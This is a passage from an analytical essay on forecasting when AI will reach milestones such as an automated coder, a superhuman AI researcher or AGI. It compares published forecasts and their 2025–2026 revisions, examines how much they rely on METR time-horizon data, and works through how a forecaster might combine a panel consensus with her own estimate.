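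|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, August 2026 | Automated coder | Fastest technically feasible pace | Nov 2027 (Kokotajlo), Jan 2029 (Halstead), Jan 2030 (Lifland) | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 | About the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 | Earlier, in August 2025 |
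| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | Arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | – |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better at every task | No major disruption to science | 2047 | 2060, in 2022 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better in every occupation | No major disruption to science | 2116 | 2164, in 2022 |

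The last two rows come from one survey and describe events that sound nearly the same. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the median forecast by 69 years, far more than any revision in the table.

Many individuals also forecast when AGI will arrive. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about a dozen of them, including the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have each made at least two forecasts with roughly similar definitions of AGI. It places their forecasts at four dates between 2023 and April 2026, so it is better evidence of which way the forecasts moved than of how far.

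### Earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the longest detailed record of revisions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, 2026) collects their median dates for AGI, which they now define as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The final row of the table subtracts 1.5 years from both medians because the project said they had moved earlier by that much in April 2026.

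| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

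Kokotajlo's median didn't change in 2023 or 2024. It had already dropped from 2029 to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022. Lifland's forecast had been 2050 in mid-2022, and he moved it six years earlier during 2024 alone. At least in this pair, the shortening over those two years came from the person with the longer timeline. FutureSearch's chart also shows that most people, though not all, moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025.

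Lifland attributed his move to 2038 to faster progress than he had expected, probably including GPT-4. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2035, but thinks it was at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. That is copying or close to it, though those people may have had good arguments. The gap between the two men's forecasts shrank from 11 years to three between January 2024 and April 2025, and some of that must be because they were working on the same scenario.

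In 2025 the dates moved later, and the causes were mixed:

- Kokotajlo's move to 2028 came mainly from an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how much AI would still lack after it had mastered the benchmarks. He suspected that a slowdown in the gains from making models larger had also shaped his intuitions.
- Lifland moved earlier in April because two versions of the group's model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. In July he moved two years later, partly because the group had found errors in that model. His other reason was "downlift", the finding in a trial by the research group METR that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.
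- Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 in August, after what he called a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.
- The group then built a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

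Much of the 2025 drift therefore came from the group correcting its own model, a one-off change of method. FutureSearch found that Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. These forecasters presumably had reasons other than the bug in the group's code, although many of them read the group's work.

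Press reports made the shift look bigger than it was by treating differences between measures and between forecasters as revisions. *AI 2027* described its authors' most likely year, which was earlier than their medians. Several newspapers compared that year with the new model's median, and some took the website's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's parameters.

### What moved the automated coder in April 2026

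In early April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the causes but not how much each contributed.

The model relied on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Roughly speaking, the model extrapolated the trend in horizons until they reached a required length, and forecast that the automated coder would arrive then. Its forecast could therefore change with the current horizon, the time the horizon takes to double, or the required length.

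The updated forecast uses METR's revised set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and adds three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

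A plain exponential gives a rough idea of the shares. If the 80% horizon is one hour today and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching a three-year horizon takes log₂(6,000) = 12.6 doublings, and reaching a one-year horizon takes 11.0. The table shows how many months those doublings take.

| | Requirement of three years | Requirement of one year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months | 69 | 60 |
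| Doubling every 4 months | 50 | 44 |

Together, the lower requirement and the faster doubling time shift the date by 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for nine of those months if it is applied first and six if it is applied second, or roughly a quarter to a third of the total. The faster doubling time accounts for the rest. The group's actual model lets growth accelerate, so its dates moved less, by about a year and a half for Kokotajlo. If the same shares apply, the lower requirement explains something like four to six months of that.

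Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although he cut the doubling time by less and the project doesn't list a lower requirement among his changes. New data and a faster trend were evidently enough to move it that far.

The effects of the new models and the revised tasks are harder to separate, because both affected the forecast through the doubling time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, which had become too short for the best models. To separate the two effects, a forecaster would first fit the trend to the old models on both sets of tasks and then add the new models, since only the second step measures new evidence about AI progress.

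Kokotajlo lowered his guess of the horizon that corresponds to the milestone, but he didn't change the definition of the milestone. He lowered it because of Opus 4.6, which was also one of the new points on the trend, so the same model moved his date in two ways. This isn't necessarily double counting, because a model can have the expected horizon and still be more useful than expected at that horizon.

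### August and November 2026

The August revision was smaller. Kokotajlo moved from mid-2028 to November 2027 and Lifland from mid-2030 to January 2030, although the method had changed a lot. The forecast of the automated coder no longer relied on time horizons alone. It also used AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. Uplift got the most weight.

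Lifland and colleagues also describe a simple version of the uplift method, which assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

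The starting value for the uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey gave 4, which is probably too high. The method gives a date of May 2029 if the starting value is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4.

Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that the three methods agreed closely. But the same person chose the parameters for all three, and the authors admit that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views. The second input is also their own, a comparison of events with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in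 July.

On 5 November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks there. The researchers estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

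Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

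METR's report was the biggest single cause. The authors took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then applied several methods to the new evidence:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
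| Extrapolate self-reported speed-up of researchers' work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate speed-up per point of a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match the 1.7× estimate | February 2027 |

The last method depends heavily on the tail of the model's distribution. If only a few per cent of Kokotajlo's simulations reached a 1.7× speed-up by November, the forecast comes from those few, and nobody had a reason to check that part carefully. When the authors also required the simulations to match a 1.2× speed-up in May, the forecast date moved later. They looked into why the observed progress had been so unlikely under their model but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

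Most of the other methods extrapolate figures that come from Anthropic or describe its progress, so they are not independent confirmation. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that the trend had hardly changed apart from one jump. Adding Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

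The same report moved people by very different amounts. Zvi made only minor changes because he had already believed AI companies' reports of their own progress. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought those who moved a lot were mostly correcting a failure to update earlier. If he is right, the November revision was large more because of that delay than because of how much the world changed that month.

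### Why Metaculus seemed to go the other way

The Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI moved later overall between August 2025 and July 2026, even though AI Futures moved its own forecasts sharply earlier during 2026. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of starting date.

The year to July 2026 covers both the end of the 2025 lengthening in timelines and the shortening in spring 2026. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved half a year earlier, from the end of 2029 in August 2025 to about mid-2029 in April 2026. Lifland's was almost unchanged, at 2033 in July 2025 and about mid-2033 in April 2026. Comparing only the forecasts from those dates hides the movement in between.

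A median forecast date also moves later when time passes without the event, even if there is no other news. Suppose someone in January 2026 gives an event a 20% chance of occurring in each year from 2026 to 2030. The median is mid-2028. If 2026 passes without the event, the remaining four years get 25% each and the median becomes the end of 2028, six months later than before. A year without a system that passed the Metaculus tests would have had a similar effect.

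The forecasts are also about different events. For the question to resolve, someone has to build a single system, run it through all the tests and announce the result. An AI company has no commercial reason to make its best model play an Atari game under the question's rules. The question's forecast date could therefore move later while the date for an automated coder moves earlier, and both changes could be correct.

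### How much depends on METR

METR first published its chart of time horizons in March 2025, so it can't explain the earlier shortening. Since then it has become the main shared input of the people who publish their reasoning:

- The AI Futures model used METR's horizons as its main evidence until August 2026 and still uses them as one of three methods.
- A METR researcher published another timelines model in early 2026, which METR describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures one.
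- Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, extrapolated the horizons until AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, the point at which he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially.
- The November shift came mainly from another METR product, the report on Anthropic.

Greenblatt's calculation shows how sensitive such dates are to the doubling time. He used a doubling time of 170 days and got four years, which implies 8.6 doublings. From METR's data, he estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 210 days historically. At those rates, 8.6 doublings would take 3.2 or 4.9 years.

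In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current task suite. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) ends its chart at about 17 hours of human work in April 2026 and mentions other studies that suggest 17 weeks or more. Seventeen 40-hour weeks are 40 times as long as 17 hours, which is 21 months of progress at one doubling every four months. That is longer than the whole revision of April 2026.

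An error at the top of the scale also distorts the trend. Suppose the true 50% horizon grew from 3 hours to 24 hours over the past year, doubling every four months, but METR measured only 16 hours because its suite had too few long tasks. The measured doubling time would be five months. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours in about 26 months if extrapolated from the true figures, and in about 35 months if extrapolated from the measured ones. About two of the nine months of error come from the wrong starting point, and the rest come from the wrong slope. The measured horizon could instead be too high if the few long tasks in the suite happened to suit the newest models.

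Even a perfectly measured horizon depends on which tasks are used. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, though its author had expected a factor of four. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is shorter than on METR's tasks by a factor of two or three. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. Redwood Research's post, from earlier in 2026, didn't find the gap growing quickly.

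A constant gap matters much less to a forecast than a growing one. If real tasks are always 2.5 times harder than METR's, the forecast date moves 1.3 doublings later, or about five months. If the gap keeps growing, the horizon on real tasks is doubling more slowly than METR's, and the delay gets longer the further out the forecast goes. Naam's evidence covers OpenAI's tasks from June to October 2026, a short period for judging a trend.

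Most of the published models rely on METR's figures, so they amount to fewer independent forecasts than their number suggests. If those figures are too high, most of the models' dates are too early. Forecasters outside this group, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, give much later dates, but for a more demanding event.

### Building a comparable set

Averaging Kokotajlo's November 2027, Metaculus's August 2028 and the expert panel's 2050 would give a date around 2035, but it would not be a forecast of any particular event because the three dates are for different milestones. A forecaster has to choose one milestone first. Converting between milestones is risky because people disagree about the time between them. In January 2026, Kokotajlo expected AGI about a year after the automated coder, while Lifland expected a gap of about three years.

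She should leave out dates without a usable definition. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" but, as Lee points out, doesn't define AGI. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 couldn't be tested without a long operational definition from an outsider. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to supply one, and judged the prediction unlikely to come true.

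Conditional forecasts also need converting to unconditional ones. The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which has a median probability of 80%. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and the unconditional median is later than 2050. The 40% is approximate because the two medians come from separate questions. The AI Futures dates assume nobody slows AI down. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would rule out an automated coder by November 2027, Kokotajlo's 50% for that date becomes 0.7 × 50% = 35%.

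For revisions, the cleanest set is the automated coder, using only the two authors who answered every time:

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Average of the two | Start of 2031 | Mid-2029 | December 2028 |

The average moved by a year and a half in the spring and by about half a year in the summer. Halstead joined in August, but his forecast of January 2029 is so close to the others' average that including it changes the average by only days. The new methods and the clarified condition affect the summer revision, so even the forecasts in this set aren't perfectly comparable over time.

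For the level, probabilities by a fixed date work better than dates. Lifland gives a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives after October 2070, and a few possibilities that remote would dominate an average of dates. The August distributions imply roughly these chances of an automated coder by the end of 2030, after interpolating between the published points:

| Author | Chance by the end of 2030 |
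|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 92% |
| Halstead | 64% |
| Lifland | 55% |
| Average | 70% |

The November update focuses on the superhuman AI researcher, so its dates don't belong in the same column. In the group's model the automated coder normally comes first, so an author who now expects the superhuman researcher in 2027 must have raised his estimate of the chance of an automated coder by 2030. Lifland's estimate had the most room to rise. The three authors' forecasts have probably moved much closer together since August, mostly because they all read the same report.

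## Whether to extrapolate the drift in AI timelines

In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures group moved its forecasts to earlier dates. A forecaster who starts from the group's consensus has to decide whether to expect a fourth move in the same direction and make part of it now. That means choosing λ for a group whose main forecasts nobody can check yet.

### The case for moving now

Everyone on FutureSearch's chart who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, including the chart's author. He wrote that he felt he knew which way he would update next, and took that feeling as a reason to update right away.

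The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His subject is the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the reasoning applies to any forecast. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he still became more worried when he used the improved ones, because he had not let that expectation affect his forecast. In an earlier report he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which together imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI exists. He realised that he would be far more worried than that if he were facing it, so his 5% had been too low.

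The same check works for a timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. She thinks there is an 80% chance that next spring's models will impress her, and in that case she would say 60%. If they disappoint her, she would say 30%. Her forecast today should be

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54%

Although she is fairly sure she will end up at 60%, she should move by only four points, because disappointing evidence would then lower her forecast by 24 points.

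Carlsmith also notes that a forecaster should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that her probability will one day be x times as high. If she is at 20% and thinks she will probably be at 40% within a year, her 20% is too low.

The argument assumes that a forecaster's later opinion will be better than her present one. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying. He knows that a crash will seem more likely once he is on the plane, but this gives him no reason to raise his estimate beforehand. On AI, Carlsmith trusts his later self more, because his later self will have seen more. A forecaster who tends to get carried away by product launches might trust her later self less.

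Evidence that she can foresee supports a positive λ only if the other panel members have failed to allow for it. Zvi suspects they did fail to before November, and asks whether people really needed METR researchers to tell them what the AI companies were already saying about their own pace. Panels can also be slow because, as in economic surveys, each member moves cautiously on part of the evidence.

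### What the past revisions can show

The AI Futures Project's records of two authors' median dates for AGI go back to 2018, when Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070, judging by a probability he gave on Metaculus. Both medians moved earlier for several years, which looks like drift, but they moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

Across both men, 11 of the 15 revisions that followed an earlier one went in the same direction as the one before. If each direction were a coin toss, 11 or more would match about 6% of the time. But the two men talk to each other, use the same model and changed direction within months of each other, so there are far fewer than 15 independent comparisons.

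The size of the drift is even harder to estimate. In April 2025, the average of their two medians was the start of 2030. It moved 1.75 years later by the summer and another 1.25 years later by November, did not change until January 2026, and moved 1.5 years earlier by April. Regressing each revision on the one before gives a slope of about 0.5, with a standard error of nearly 0.6.

However, much of the movement in 2025 came from the group correcting and replacing its own model. If we count that movement as a single revision of three years, the next revision went 1.5 years the other way and the slope is −0.5. So the sign of the drift depends on how we divide up the revisions.

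Even the positive reading should hardly change the estimate of λ. If scattered information explains a slope of 0.47, λ is about 0.9, with a standard error of about 2. The economic series suggest that λ typically varies by about 0.4 between subjects, so the estimate of 0.9 should get less than 4% of the weight.

The moves earlier in 2026 add less than three independent observations, because METR's data affected all of them.

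### Why median dates drift later on their own

Median dates are also a poor measure of drift, because they move even when nobody learns anything. If a panel always gives an event a 10% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't already arrived, its median date moves one year later for each year that passes without the event.

| Forecast made at the start of | Median date | Chance of arrival by the end of 2032 |
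|---|---|---|
| 2026 | August 2032 | 52% |
| 2027, if it hasn't arrived | August 2033 | 47% |
| 2028, if it hasn't arrived | August 2034 | 41% |
| 2029, if it hasn't arrived | August 2035 | 34% |

The median is always about 6.6 years away, so the predicted date moves one year later every year. Someone who looks only at the dates will see three consecutive revisions in the same direction and may conclude that the panel is slow to admit it was too optimistic.

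The fixed-date probability in the last column falls too, but that column covers only the cases in which the event didn't arrive. In 2026 there is a 10% chance that it does, and the probability then jumps to 100%. The average over both cases is

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 46.9 = 52%

which is where the panel started. The mean date behaves in the same way. If arrivals come at the end of a year, the expected wait is ten years. There is a 90% chance that the expected date moves one year later and a 10% chance that it moves nine years earlier, so the average change is zero.

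To test a panel like this one, you would need many questions, including those that resolved early. Out of 100 such questions, about ten would resolve in the first year, each with a rise of 48 points, and the other 90 would each fall by about five points. If you left out the ten because they were no longer open, you would find a steady downward drift and a large positive λ, even though the panel was right throughout.

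All forecasts of AGI so far come from the no-arrival side of that table, so a perfect panel's dates would have moved later. How much later depends on p, the chance the panel gave to the year that passed, and f, the chance per year that it gives to dates around the median. Once the year is over, the panel has to cover another p/2 of its old distribution to reach the halfway point, so

shift in the median ≈ p/(2f)

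With the constant 10% chance, the median moves by about one year. The median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, which is 2050, would move much less. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, they give a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065, so f is about 2%. If they had given AGI a 1% chance of arriving in the year that passed, their median would move by three months.

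If the yearly chance had stayed constant, Kokotajlo and Lifland's average median would have moved nine months later between April 2025 and January 2026. It moved three years later, so most of that move needs another explanation. Their moves to earlier dates in 2026 were slightly larger than they look, because the passage of time alone would have moved the medians later.

Another drawback of dates is that a change of a few percentage points can move a late median by many more years than an early one. This is because a forecast tends to become less certain as it moves later, spreading over more years in its long right tail, as a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog explains. For all these reasons, a forecaster should apply λ to the probability of arrival by a fixed date and convert back to a median only at the end.

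The Forecasting Research Institute has carefully measured one revision of roughly the kind needed, but a single revision can't show drift. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked its panel how much impact AI would have by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About 15% of these participants moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one.

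### What resolved AI forecasts show

Shorter-term questions about AI have already resolved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored a survey in which 421 people predicted, about a year ahead, the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, which ran it. Respondents expected fast progress, and half thought machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

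| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
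| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the starting value the survey gave them was months old. The bolder respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have given $19.2 billion from the correct starting value of $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

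They also put the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings at 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and similar weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. Their Brier score on these questions was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% to each.

Other groups were further off, and mostly predicted too little progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and that earlier models had together already solved three. The miss is therefore less serious than the percentages suggest, but the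 panel's later forecasts were also low. In the spring of 2026, the experts expected the longest task that AI could do with 80% success to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% that September. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far.

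Todd says his errors came from not knowing, in early 2025, whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast something halfway between that pace and the older trend. The faster pace continued. By the end of 2025 he had noticed this, and his forecasts improved. A positive λ fitted to his early errors would have made his later forecasts too aggressive.

*AI 2027* was wrong in the opposite direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that reality was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but about half of those concerned computing power. The SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late, but its revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In November, Lifland and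 colleagues judged that one measure, how much AI speeds up AI research, was five months ahead of the scenario.

Some of the boldest predictions about when AI capabilities would arrive have also failed. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the review *2025 in AI predictions* marks as mostly false. The review marks as false a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of open problems in mathematics, that year. But in a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one in September 2026, which mathematicians have yet to validate. If it holds up, the 60% forecast was less than a year too early, while the researchers' median was about 28 years too late.

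So the errors went in both directions. Forecasters mostly underestimated test scores and revenue, and those who followed AI less closely underestimated them more. The most enthusiastic people were too early, and the AI Digest respondents expected the public to be more concerned than it was.

### From benchmarks to arrival dates

Underestimating test scores matters for λ only if the error carries over to the arrival date. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a panel expects AI to master programming benchmarks in 2030 and to reach AGI in 2050. AI masters the benchmarks in 2028, in half the expected time. If the panel was wrong only about the benchmarks, the remaining 20 years still apply and AGI comes in 2048. If progress is twice as fast as the panel expected all the way to AGI, the 24 years become 12 and AGI comes in 2038.

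How much of the error carries over depends on what is left for AI to do after it masters the benchmarks, and forecasters disagree most about that. According to Epoch AI, for example, the timelines of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ in large part because they disagree about how well benchmarks predict performance on real work. AI research tends to be messier than benchmark problems, with slower feedback.

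In the survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's arrival dates.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the near-term predictions in a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The predictions had a Brier score of about 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. Rethink Priorities warns that accuracy on near-term questions may not predict accuracy on long-term ones.

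Revenue is better evidence than test scores because customers pay for work that AI actually does. Forecasters underestimated revenue as well, which is a reason to expect panels with late dates to move them somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show how much of the correction they have already made.

### A range for λ

Hamill tested 2,070 days of weather forecasts from one unchanged model. The AI forecasts can't yet be checked against an actual arrival date, and they have had perhaps half a dozen independent revisions, made with changing methods. Telling a λ of 0.5 from zero would take about 36 independent revisions, even with the quicker test that compares each revision with the next. Quarterly updates would provide that many in about nine years, and most of the AI Futures forecasts put the event earlier than that.

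So we have to choose λ mostly by reasoning about the panel. For forecasts of advanced AI, a defensible approach is to start at zero and stay between −0.2 and 0.3. These limits are judgments that depend on how the panel gets its information.

The upper end suits a broad panel such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, whose members come from many fields and whose short-range forecasts have lagged more than once. It is below the economic surveys' average of 0.44 because those forecasts looked only about a year ahead and because AI forecasters share most of their information. A λ above 0.3 would need evidence that the panel's probabilities for a fixed date have lagged, as well as its benchmark forecasts.

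The lower end suits a small group that has just jumped because of a single source. If random noise in each published forecast has a third of the variance of real news, λ is −0.2. AI Futures' move in November, which rested mainly on METR's report, is close to this case. Mother Jones reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of the report's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. Zvi agrees with the direction of the recent updates but worries that some people are taking them too far. He also suspects that AI Futures was catching up on old evidence. If so, it may have finished, which would make λ zero. If it overreacted, λ would be negative.

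If a panel keeps the same members and method and its probability for a fixed date rises from 30% to 40%, the range gives a base between 38% and 43%.

Asking the same people the same short-term questions several times before the questions resolve would narrow the uncertainty more quickly. Twenty questions about benchmarks, revenue and use of AI at work, asked four times in a year, would give 60 revisions with known outcomes. One surprising model would move many of the answers together, so there would be fewer than 60 independent revisions. The revisions would still show whether the panel's forecasts lag within a single year.

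## A worked forecast from a shifted AI timelines consensus

The panel in this example is illustrative, as are its figures and the forecaster's. Twenty people forecast the chance that some AI company will have an automated coder by the end of 2030. Outsiders can't observe whether a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI, so the panel agrees that an evaluator with access to the company will decide. If a pause in AI development delays the milestone past 2030, the answer is no.

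The panel published 30% last quarter and publishes 40% now. The forecaster wrote down 60% before she looked at the new figure.

### Six possible answers

The organisers switched from the median to the mean this quarter. Last quarter's figure would have been 34% using the mean, so she applies λ only to the remaining six points of the shift.

She tries three values of λ. Zero keeps the panel's latest figure, 0.3 is the upper end of the range that seemed defensible for forecasts of advanced AI, and −0.25 is slightly below the lower end, to allow for an unusually noisy panel. She takes w from the formula for the best weight, assuming that she is typically off by 13 points and the panel by 10. This gives a w of 0.10 if their errors have a correlation of 0.7, and 0.32 if the correlation is 0.3.

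| | Base | Forecast at w = 0.10 | Forecast at w = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −0.25 | 38.5% | 40.7% | 45.4% |
| λ = 0 | 40% | 42% | 46.4% |
| λ = 0.3 | 41.8% | 43.6% | 47.6% |

The answers range from about 41% to 48%. Varying λ across its range moves the forecast by two or three points, while varying w across its range moves it by four or five, because λ multiplies a revision of six points and w multiplies a gap of about 20. With these ranges, w matters more whenever the gap is more than about twice the revision. A forecaster at 45% would have more reason to worry about λ.

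She follows much of the same news as the panel but has some evidence of her own, so she chooses λ = 0 and w = 0.2. Her forecast is 44%.

### From one date to a whole distribution

The same method works for any other date. For each of several years, she writes down her own probability that an automated coder will exist by the end of that year, reads the panel's probability from its distribution, and moves a fifth of the way from the panel's figure to hers.

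| By the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 8% | 18% | 40% | 52% | 66% | 78% | 88% |
| Own estimate | 15% | 32% | 60% | 74% | 85% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined | 9% | 21% | 44% | 56% | 70% | 81% | 90% |

The combined median is around the end of 2031. The remaining 10% covers arrival after 2050 or never, and she shouldn't spread it over the earlier years to make the column add up to 100%.

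If she uses a λ other than zero, she applies it to the panel's revision at each date and then checks that the resulting chances never fall from one date to the next. At λ = 0.3, they will fall between two dates if the panel has cut its probability for that interval by more than about three-quarters.

She can also use the table to calculate her later forecasts. If 2027 ends without an automated coder or other news, her 44% for 2030 becomes (44 − 9)/(100 − 9), or 38%. She can write that down now so that she doesn't later mistake the fall for a change of mind.

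### Why averaging median years misleads

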